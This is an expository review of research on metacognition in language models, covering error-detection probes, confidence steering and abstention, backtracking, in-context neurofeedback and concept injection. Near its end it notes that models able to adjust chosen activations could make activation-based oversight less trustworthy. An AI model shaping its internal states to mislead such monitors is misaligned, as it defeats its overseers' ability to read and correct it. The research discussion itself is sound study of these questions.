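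| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| Second answers right | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| Right answers approved | 98% | 95% |
| Wrong answers approved | 68% | 50% |
| *AUROC for the verdict on wrong answers* | | |
| Answer log-probability | .481 | .534 |
| Verbal confidence | .737 | .655 |
| Probe at the newline | .958 | .917 |
| *AUROC for whether a changed wrong answer becomes right* | | |
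| Best combination of the model's outputs | .475 | .575 |
| Probe at the newline | .614 | .679 |

Gemma rarely rejects a right answer, but it also misses about two-thirds of its errors. In one analysis of 1,764 wrong answers, it rejected 540 and then changed 528 of those. It also changed about 328 wrong answers that it had just approved, or 38 percent of all the changes. The verdict therefore strongly influences whether Gemma revises an answer, but doesn't fully determine it.

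Only about a third of the changed answers became correct, whether or not Gemma had noticed the error. The 3.7-percentage-point rise in accuracy may not come entirely from checking. The first prompt forbade any reasoning, while replies to the last one often included some. Gemma might have made part of the gain without checking, just by answering the question again with freedom to reason. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier work, where only the later prompts gave the full instructions.

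For Gemma's wrong answers, two analyses in the same paper both favor verbal confidence over log-probability, but they differ on the size of the gap (.737 against .481 in one, .703 against .530 in the other). In Qwen, verbal confidence did better only on the wrong answers. Over all of Qwen's answers, log-probability predicted the verdict slightly better (.750 against .703).

The scores of .481 for average log-probability and .737 for verbal confidence measure how well each predicts Gemma's own verdict. The gap shows that Gemma's confidence rating and its verdict share something that average log-probability lacks, but it doesn't show that the rating is a better guide to the truth. The two measures were about equally good at predicting whether Gemma's first answer was correct, with AUROCs of .76 for log-probability and .74 for verbal confidence.

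### An error signal before the request to check

Kumaran and colleagues then found that Gemma's verdict is largely settled before the prompt asks for it. They trained probes on the layer 30 activations at the newline, which comes before the request to check and so can't be influenced by it. Over all answers, the probe predicted the coming "Y" or "N" with an AUROC of .986, compared with .908 for log-probability, verbal confidence and actual correctness combined. Its score also correlated at .91 with the strength of the verdict, measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of "Y" and "N".

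A repeat of the patching experiment tested whether Gemma uses this information. It measured error detection with d′, here the gap between how readily Gemma approves right and wrong answers. Scrambling the answer's tokens lowered d′ from 1.17 to .09, so Gemma could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised d′ to .89, recovering about 74 percent of the loss. Restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 or the prompt's last token at layer 35 recovered all of it.

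Erasing only the newline's activations did little harm to Gemma's error detection. Erasing the last answer token's activations as well reduced it much more, which supports the view that this token holds a copy of the signal. In layer 27, d′ was .82 with only the answer token erased and .31 with both erased. The newline is therefore sufficient for much of Gemma's error detection but not necessary for it.

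Qwen showed the same pattern, with a recovery of about 70 percent at the newline. But scrambling its answers lowered d′ only from 1.44 to .83. Qwen could still partly predict which answers were wrong without usable information about what they were, presumably because some questions look hard. Some of its measured error detection is therefore a judgment about the question, the same confound that Moran and Whiting found in confidence ratings.

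A further test with Gemma varied the answer while keeping the question the same, so question difficulty can't explain the results. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers of different plausibility, and the prompt presented each as "the candidate's answer". Gemma approved 31 percent of the plausible answers, 11 percent of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2 percent of the unrelated ones. It approved 59 percent of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. Since the approval rate changed with the answer, Gemma must be assessing how well each answer fits the question. Its own errors may be the hardest to reject because they are the wrong answers it finds most plausible, not because it recognises them as its own.

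### Predicting which corrections will work

The April study's most ambitious claim is that the newline also encodes whether the model can fix its error. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe had an AUROC of .614 for predicting which ones would become right.

The combined outputs scored .475, which is below chance and means only that they contained no usable information, so the fair baseline is .5, or the .53 reached by the strength of the verdict alone. The improvement is statistically significant (p < .01), and Qwen's is similar in size. It would still be a poor basis for deciding which answers a system should revise.

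Kumaran and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. The first is that the probe picks up surface features of the text. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored .564 for the verdict and .585 for the correctness of the second answer. The verdict score is far below the probe's, but the correctness score is not far below .614, though those last two scores may not cover the same questions.

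The other explanation is that the probe measures how well Gemma knows the topic. They had Gemma answer each question 20 more times and recorded the share of right answers. The probe still improved predictions after they accounted for this share. They also found that a probe for this share and the probe for the verdict point in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine of .007, and concluded that the signals are independent. That argument is weaker because activations have thousands of dimensions, and probes can read related information along different directions. In the same paper, for example, a probe trained on another task predicted Gemma's trivia verdicts with an AUROC of .934, although its cosine with the trivia probe was only .132.

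That other task was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The analysis used only "neutral" items because Gemma rarely changed its answer on the rest. Verbal confidence predicted little (.567 for verdicts on wrong answers), but the newline probe reached .813. It reached .862 when predicting whether a correction would succeed, much higher than on trivia. Correcting a label is also simpler, because only two of the three labels remain once Gemma has rejected one, while a wrong trivia answer has many possible alternatives.

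The probes for successful corrections did not transfer between the tasks. The probe trained on trivia scored .547 on MNLI, and the one trained on MNLI scored .477 on trivia. If Gemma has a general signal that it can correct an error, these probes didn't find it. More likely, each probe learned which kinds of mistake Gemma can correct in its own task.

### Whether this is a second-order architecture

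Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models spontaneously implement a second-order confidence architecture. The word "architecture" suggests a separate module, but the evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a model's evaluation of its answer is partly independent of the process that produced it. At the newline after the answer, the same layers that produced the answer run again with the finished answer as input. This could give the network new information even if no part of it specialises in evaluation.

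The experiments also don't isolate such a part. Disrupting a token position isn't like damaging an area of the brain, because every position uses the same weights.

There is also some doubt about what the signal represents. In the abstention study described earlier, Kumaran trained probes on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, using activations from just after the answer. A probe predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain had an AUROC of .94, while one predicting whether the answer was right reached only .66. At the end of the question, before any answer, the AUROCs were .68 for abstention and .53 for correctness. So most of the signal forms after the answer, as the second-order account predicts, but it mainly predicts what the model will do. It resembles the confidence of Koriat and Goldsmith's students on deceptive questions, which guided their decisions much more reliably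 than it indicated whether they were right.

In the April study, probes also found information that the model doesn't appear to use. They could decode the coming verdict from tokens after the newline, yet restoring those tokens did not improve error detection. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case. When a model had output the wrong value, a probe on its last layer still identified the right one 73.9 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

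A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect information in its activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's predictions correlated at .80 with accuracy, but the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular and the model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but doesn't report it. The probes used activations from before the model answered, so the information may concern the question's difficulty more than any particular mistake.

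Using outside software to act on such a signal doesn't always help. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected errors that the models' stated confidence did not reflect. When a probe flagged an error, prompting the model again corrected wrong solutions and made right ones wrong at similar rates.

Most of the evidence comes from answers of one to three tokens, given without reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues repeated part of the March study with Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping at the newline still changed the model's confidence ratings, but noising there had no effect. Information about confidence had built up over the written reasoning and was as strong at the last token of the reasoning as at the newline. A model that reasons before answering can apparently draw on this information at many positions, so erasing it at one of them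 has little effect.

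## Inside the model: what makes it abstain or change course

A probe can detect an error that the model does nothing about. To find out whether a signal controls behaviour, an experimenter has to change the signal and see whether the model acts differently. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) did this for the decision to abstain, using factual questions with four possible answers each.

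### Four phases

| Phase | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four answers | Measure confidence before abstaining is an option |
| 2 | Choose an answer or abstain | See whether that confidence predicts abstention |
| 3 | The same as Phase 2, with activation steering | Change confidence and see whether abstention changes |
| 4 | Answer only if confidence is above a stated threshold | Change the decision rule |

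Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in Phases 1, 2 and 4. They used only Gemma in Phase 3, which requires access to activations. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions, so the results describe models that do use the option to abstain.

In Phase 1, confidence was the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled using a separate set of 1,000 questions so that it matched how often the model was right. GPT-4o got 63.7 percent of the questions right. In Phase 2, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had one. GPT-4o then abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, answered 30.0 percent correctly and got 13.4 percent wrong.

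The answers GPT-4o still gave were somewhat more accurate, at 69.1 percent, but for every 100 questions it gave up about 34 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. Assuming it would otherwise have answered as in Phase 1, it withheld 53 percent of its right answers and 63 percent of its wrong ones, so its withdraw delta was only about .10.

### The point of indifference

Kumaran and colleagues modelled the decision to abstain with a logistic rule:

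P(abstain) = σ(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>C</sub>C + β<sub>D</sub>D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

C is the confidence from Phase 1. D is the share of 20 other runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, so a higher D means an easier question. The function σ equals one half when the expression in brackets is zero. Answering and abstaining are therefore equally likely when

C* = −(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>D</sub>D) / β<sub>C</sub>

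Kumaran and colleagues put GPT-4o's point of indifference, C*, at about 77 percent confidence, but the figure depends heavily on which predictors the regression includes. With confidence as the only predictor, β<sub>0</sub> is 2.746 and β<sub>C</sub> is −4.871, which gives a C* of 56 percent. The published coefficients give 77 percent when the regression also includes difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text and ten measures of the question's meaning, with difficulty and availability set to their averages and the ten measures set to zero. Both regressions describe the same choices, so 77 percent can't be treated as a threshold inside GPT-4o. The slope is more stable. Near the point of indifference, an extra .1 of confidence lowers the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

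Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other predictor, which is good evidence that the model doesn't abstain merely because a question looks hard. But the regression with every predictor fitted the choices only moderately (pseudo-R² = .139, where 1 is a perfect fit), so much of the decision remains unexplained.

In all four models, verbal confidence also helped to predict abstention after Kumaran and colleagues had accounted for the token probabilities, even though it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. They take this as a sign that a second-order evaluation contributes to the decision, but grant that it isn't proof. A simpler explanation is that both measures are noisy readings of one signal, so combining them gives a better estimate of it than either does alone.

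### Following a stated threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than T percent confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose. Setting the probability of abstaining to one half again gives the threshold at which GPT-4o is indifferent, with confidence C now in percent:

T* = 1.80C − 97.6

T* is the required confidence level at which a model abstains about half the time. If the model followed the instruction exactly, T* would equal its own confidence, C. When GPT-4o is 80 percent confident, its T* is only 46. When it is 54 percent confident, its T* is about zero, so it often abstains even when the prompt allows any answer. GPT-4o adjusts in the right direction but is far too cautious. It also gives its own confidence too much weight, with T* rising at a slope of 1.80 against C instead of the ideal 1. Gemma gives its confidence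 too little weight (a slope of .66), and only DeepSeek comes close to the ideal.

Gemma can link its confidence to a stated rule, but how reliably it does so also depends on the wording of the prompt. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100.

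### Steering Gemma towards an answer

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it had the option to abstain. As in the study of Gemma's verbal confidence, they built a steering vector from the difference between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, but this time they used activations at the end of the prompt. They then added or subtracted the vector on 500 other questions.

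Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of these. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent. The effect was largest around layer 31, about halfway through the network.

Kumaran and colleagues studied how the steering worked using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attributed 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26 percent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice, and concluded that confidence causes abstention.

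### Did steering move confidence or the choice?

That conclusion is less secure than the percentages suggest. Kumaran and colleagues defined high and low confidence by a margin:

m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining)

The two probabilities averaged .64 and .12 in the high group and .29 and .27 in the low group, so Gemma was close to abstaining on the low-group questions. The steering vector therefore mixes how sure Gemma was of its answer with how close it was to abstaining. It could push Gemma towards answering even if only the second component had any effect.

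The mediation analysis has the same problem. It measures the shift in confidence as the change in m, but Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when m was negative. Any intervention that changes the choice must therefore change m. This means the analysis can't show that confidence changed before the choice did, or divide the effect between confidence and the decision rule. The published shares also don't add up to 100 percent. Besides the 67 and 26 percent, there is a direct effect 39 percent as large as the total, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to the non-linear model.

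The margin m can change without any change in the model's confidence in its answer. Before steering, Gemma's best answer had an average probability of .37 and abstaining had .25, which leaves .38 for the other three answers. Suppose steering only lowers the probability of abstaining to .05, and the four answers keep their relative probabilities. They then share .95 instead of .75, and the best one rises to .47. The margin grows from .12 to .42. In the analysis, this would count as a large shift in confidence, but the best answer's share of the four answers' total probability stays at .49.

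Under steering, the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining moved in opposite directions (r = −.89). The same arithmetic weakens this evidence too, because all five probabilities add up to one, so some opposition is unavoidable.

Steering mainly changed how often Gemma answered and had little effect on which errors it avoided. From the strongest low-confidence steering to the strongest high-confidence steering, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5 to 93 percent, while accuracy among those answers fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. If the answers themselves stayed the same, the strongest low-confidence steering removed about 60 percent of the right answers that Gemma gave under high-confidence steering and 68 percent of the wrong ones, a withdraw delta of .08. Steering may still have changed Gemma's confidence, because shifting confidence equally on every question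 would leave the questions' ranking unchanged, and that confidence was a weak guide to correctness in one of the paper's analyses (AUROC .62).

A better test would build the vector from Phase 1, when the model could not abstain, and then measure each answer's share among the four real answers. Kumaran and colleagues built theirs from Phase 2 because steering vectors tend to work best in the setting they come from. Their experiment is strong evidence that a direction in Gemma's middle layers controls abstention. Together with the predictions in Phase 2, it makes it plausible that confidence plays a causal role.

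*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) applied an existing steering method that raised abstention from 132 to 316 of 400 questions. Such a result shows that steering along a direction can change whether a model abstains, but the unsteered model might make that decision without using that direction.

### Familiar names and the default "I don't know"

Kumaran and colleagues treat abstention as a response to low confidence. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that declining to answer is closer to the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that recognising a name suppresses it. They split the model's activations into features, which are directions that each respond to a recognisable kind of input, and traced how these features affect one another.

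When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it can't find a record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features produces this reply. They are on by default because the format of a conversation with a user activates them, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude says basketball.

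Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport. When they weakened the same features for the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

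This control happens within a single forward pass, before the model has produced an answer. It resembles the quick feeling of knowing that precedes a memory search in people. It can fail because the model may recognize a name without knowing the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The circuit was working as usual, but it relied on recognizing Karpathy, not on knowing his papers. The "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline.

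*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that training doesn't easily correct such mistakes. Models in the study were trained to decline questions they had answered wrongly. For one class of errors, in which the activations were specific to the subject of the question, the models declined only 33 percent of new cases after training on 1,000 such errors. These activations varied too much from subject to subject for the models to learn a general pattern.

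A model's signal that a name is unfamiliar doesn't always make it more likely to decline. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones. But when asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model gave a probability of about 99 percent to "Nor", the start of the invented name. The direction carried monitoring information, but it lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal, which is the opposite of what good control requires. The blog post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a milder gap between monitoring and control in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents whether a question has an answer separately from its own tendency to abstain.

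These cases all involve missing knowledge or unanswerable questions. Models also decline requests they classify as harmful, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats that as a distinct kind of abstention. A general "refusal" feature would therefore be poor evidence of metacognition.

### Restarts under steering

Models sometimes correct a disturbance that an experimenter causes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B first described probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although the steering was still on.

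Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, or 3.8 percent of all responses. The four smaller models restarted successfully in fewer than 1 percent. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The rate also depends on steering strength, because weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering makes the text incoherent.

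Looking for a cause of restarts, McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Removing random features with similar activity had no such effect. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts still occurred without them. About half of the features were more active when the text was on topic, so the group doesn't look like a simple off-topic detector.

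A further experiment shows that a model can restart just from reading off-topic text, without noticing the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues copied the start of the off-topic responses into an unsteered model and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model on the same prompts, and about 95 percent of its restarts succeeded. Noticing the off-topic text still counts as monitoring, but the information travels through the token loop, where any reader could see it.

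The model's recovery after a restart is harder to explain. With steering still on, the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When McKenzie and colleagues instead supplied an equally long on-topic passage and let the steered model continue, the continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 when they supplied no passage. They infer that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery. Some of the rest may be a selection effect, because the comparison used 447 successful restarts but did not filter the other continuations for success.

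Models can also be made to restart more often without restarting more successfully. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7 percent, but a similar share of restarts succeeded. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction likewise increased restarts but not their success rate.

### What triggers backtracking

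Reasoning models backtrack, meaning they abandon or recheck a line of reasoning, without any steering. Backtracking doesn't always depend on written text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons through repeated internal steps instead of words. In 32 percent of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. In 72 percent of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, and 52 percent ended at the right answer. The model was also more accurate on questions where it had switched, though those questions may have differed in other ways.

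In models that reason in writing, part of what triggers backtracking occurs before the model writes "wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was trained from. They computed a steering vector from activations 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. Adding this vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often.

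The vector worked about equally well when Ward and colleagues computed it from the ordinary model's activations, but neither version made the ordinary model backtrack. The signal apparently existed before the reasoning training, which seems to have added control by connecting that signal to a new behaviour.

It is unclear what the signal represents. The vector doesn't directly raise the score of "wait", so it does more than prompt that word. But it is active through much of the text, and the model can backtrack without it. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, though the vector had a much stronger effect. Ward and colleagues conclude that the vector is one of several triggers for backtracking.

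Making a model doubt itself does not ensure that it detects its errors. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched 32,768 features of the same reasoning model for those that most raise or lower the probability of "wait". They then boosted four of these features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. Each boost made the model's reasoning 21 to 45 percent longer. With three of the features, accuracy stayed between 79 and 84 percent, compared with 81 percent before boosting. The fourth, which promotes "wait" and made the model express uncertainty, lowered accuracy to 61 percent.

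Much natural backtracking does not change the model's answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues examined three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. In 84 to 89 percent of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer but proposed it about five to nine times before stopping.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether confidence determines when a model stops. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, and built a steering vector from the difference between high and low ratings. This avoided the main weakness of the Gemma experiment, because the vector came from reports of confidence and not from the choice they wanted to explain. Steering towards high confidence lowered the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But" by .22 to .34,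 and steering towards low confidence raised it by .36 to .42.

A vector built from the difference between final answers and answers followed by more reasoning changed backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did, but it barely changed the confidence ratings. This is good evidence that the confidence vector does more than control when the model stops reasoning. Continuous steering towards high confidence from the middle of the reasoning saved about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Steering from the beginning was riskier. On a set of competition problems, it lowered the accuracy of one model, Olmo 3 32B, from 80.8 to 75.8 percent, perhaps because the model became too confident in early steps that needed checking.

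Even this experiment doesn't show that confidence normally determines when a model stops. In two of the models, activations at a proposed answer lay further along the confidence direction when the model was about to stop. The third, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, showed no such relation, although steering worked on it too. Cheng and colleagues also found runs in which a model stopped without becoming confident, generating comments about how much time it had spent before settling for its current answer.

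## Whether models can report and adjust chosen internal activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested whether a model can report its activations and shift them itself. In steering experiments, by contrast, researchers change the activations from outside. The test adapts neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience. For example, a person looks at pictures of spiders while a computer displays a fear score based on their brain activity, and the person tries to lower the score.

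### Labels made from activations

Ji-An and colleagues used 1,200 short first-person accounts of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. Half served to choose directions in the activations and half served for the tests. For each test sentence, they averaged the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens, which gives a vector **h**, and projected it onto a target direction **w**:

a = **w** · **h**

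The target direction is a list of weights, one for each number in **h**, so *a* measures how strongly the activations show a particular pattern. Sentences whose *a* is above the median get label 1, and the rest get label 0.

Logistic regression gave a target direction with a clear meaning, the one that best separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. Principal component analysis gave target directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most of these have no obvious meaning.

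Each prompt contained up to 256 labelled sentences and then one of three tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Predict the label of a new sentence | Accuracy |
| Explicit control | Write a sentence whose activations fit a given label | Cohen's d |
| Implicit control | Shift its activations towards a given label while the experimenter supplies the sentence | Cohen's d |

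Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation s:

d = (average a when aiming for label 1 − average a when aiming for label 0) / s

If the averages are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 4, d is .5.

Llama 3.1 8B reported labels more accurately as the number of examples grew. It learned the moral direction fastest and best, and did better on early components than on late ones. Control followed much the same order. It was also stronger in larger models and deeper layers, and stronger in Llama than in Qwen models of similar size. When the experimenter supplied the sentence, control was much weaker, and close to zero in early layers.

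Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activation space. They estimate that the controllable part has between 32 and 128 dimensions, because prompts aimed at the 32nd component or an earlier one moved the target more than they moved other directions on average, while prompts aimed at the 128th or 512th did not. But an early component usually moved less when prompts targeted it than when they targeted other directions. This looks more like a general shift along directions that move easily than like control of a chosen quantity.

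### What the labelled sentences have in common

A model could do well at reporting without monitoring its activations. If the sentences with label 1 describe kindness and those with label 0 describe cruelty, the model can label a new sentence by judging which of the two it describes. Any language model can learn such a pattern from examples. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal abilities beyond this kind of learning.

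Directions without a clear meaning help distinguish self-monitoring from guessing based on the text's topic, because the model has no obvious topic to guess. Above-chance accuracy on principal components therefore seems to be evidence of self-monitoring, although a direction with no obvious meaning can still correlate with something simple in the text, such as sentence length.

In one of two tests in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers on the average of each sentence's token vectors before the first layer had processed them. With as many training examples as the model had in its prompt, these classifiers predicted the component labels at least as well as the model did. The labels could therefore be predicted from the words alone.

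They also shuffled the moral labels at random before fitting the direction, which produced a direction in the model's activations unrelated to morality. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. This is strong evidence that the original success came from the meaning of the sentences.

A model's failure to report its activation along a random direction is not evidence that it has no access to its own states. People can report that they are afraid, but we would not expect them to report an arbitrary weighted sum of their brain activity. A useful meta level needs information about states that matter for the task, such as the chance of being wrong, and a random direction may be irrelevant to any task.

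### Control with the sentence held fixed

The same objection applies more strongly to explicit control, since writing a kind sentence produces the activations that go with kindness. Implicit control may have this problem too, even though the model is given the sentence instead of writing it. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, point out that the model may be preparing a kind sentence of its own while it processes the supplied one, and its activations may reflect that plan.

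Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the labelled examples. They told four models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without explaining that the score came from a probe on their activations. Some sessions rewarded one end of the probe's scale, such as positive sentiment, and others rewarded the opposite end. The two kinds of session differed significantly in the rewarded direction in 45 of 120 tests, but every effect was small (below 0.5 standard deviations), and more than half of the significant results came from the sentiment data.

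The effect is larger than chance would produce, but it isn't necessarily evidence of control. Measured positivity rose in every condition, so the displayed score rose under one rule and fell under the other. A high score beside a neutral sentence might itself make the sentence seem more positive.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They kept the scoring rule the same and asked the model to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others. They also subtracted the results of sessions with random scores. The scores came from 42 measures of the activations, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. Nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range on the scoring scale.

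When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts when they wrote the sentences and saw the resulting scores. They had learned which sentences score well, and they had no measurable advantage when the activations were in their own network.

When the sentence was held fixed, seven of ten models showed essentially no control. The gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it reached 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. These gaps are tiny, but word choice can't explain them, so they are the best evidence that feedback alone can lead a model to change how it processes a text. The experimenter does most of the monitoring in this experiment by measuring the activations and displaying the result.

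### Thinking about a word on request

Control is much easier to produce when the prompt names the target. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The paper computed each word's vector by taking the activations just before the model answered a prompt such as "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for other words.

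In every model, the activations during copying resembled the word's vector more closely after "think about" than after "don't think about". Both instructions contain the word, so its presence in the prompt can't explain the difference. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect, but sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and its negation produced little or no difference. In Claude Opus 4.1, the resemblance disappeared by the last layer, so the word was active inside the network without making the model output it.

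*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 25 open models. Nearly all could strengthen a concept in steps when the prompt asked for intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4. Many could also concentrate it in a requested part of the sentence, most reliably the end. When told not to think of the concept, most models only brought it back to the level it had when the prompt didn't mention it. No model could confine the change to a particular layer.

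Overall control ranged from .06 to .54 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger models did not consistently score higher. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored highest. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect persisted while the model factored polynomials, but it weakened as the problems got harder and was no longer clear on the hardest ones.

A model can adjust its activations without knowing what they are doing. An instruction can strengthen a concept's representation just as a question about Australia strengthens that of "Canberra", and Lindsey accepts that this kind of control may not involve introspection. In Nelson and Narens's comparison, it is like speaking into a telephone without listening. If models become good at adjusting chosen activations, people who oversee them by reading those activations will have less reason to trust the readings.

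### Detecting an injected concept

To test whether models can report their internal activations, Lindsey used concept injection. The experimenter adds a word's vector to the model's activations, as in steering, and asks the model whether it detects an injected "thought" and what the thought is about. The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't infer the answer from it. This avoids the main weakness of the neurofeedback reporting task.

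An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected word and then identified the word correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected nothing but added that the ocean remained calm.

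A further experiment tested whether models use such information without being asked to look for it. Lindsey put a random word into the model's own turn and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. It was more likely to call the word intentional if Lindsey had injected the word's vector into its activations before that turn, but not if the injection came afterwards. So the model's judgment about its output depended partly on its earlier activations, as monitoring requires.

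Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting an injection shows that a model knows its activations were changed, because it might only be registering that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injections in these trials, and they could not reliably tell such prompts from real injections even when offered both as possible answers.

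This is a good objection to the claim that models know where a disturbance came from, but a weaker one to the claim that they monitor themselves. A prompt about an obsession presumably changes the activations too, and a signal that processing has become unusual could be useful without indicating the cause. It is unclear whether the model represents "my processing is unusual" or simply says yes when its activations are unusual.

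### How detection works in Gemma

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and looked for features that affect the choice between "Yes" and "No". Their account has two stages:

1. Many features just after the injection respond to it. Each responds to disturbances in its own preferred direction, and together they cover a wide range of concepts.
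2. These features suppress a smaller group of "gate" features in later layers, especially layer 45. The gates normally promote "No", so suppressing them allows the model to answer "Yes".

The design resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku where a familiar name suppresses a default refusal to answer. Interventions support the gates' role in detection. When Macar and colleagues set the strongest gates back to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the suppressed values into a run without an injection, Gemma reported one in up to 25.1 percent of trials. It is harder to confirm that the early features cause detection, because there are so many of them and removing the most important ones had only a modest effect.

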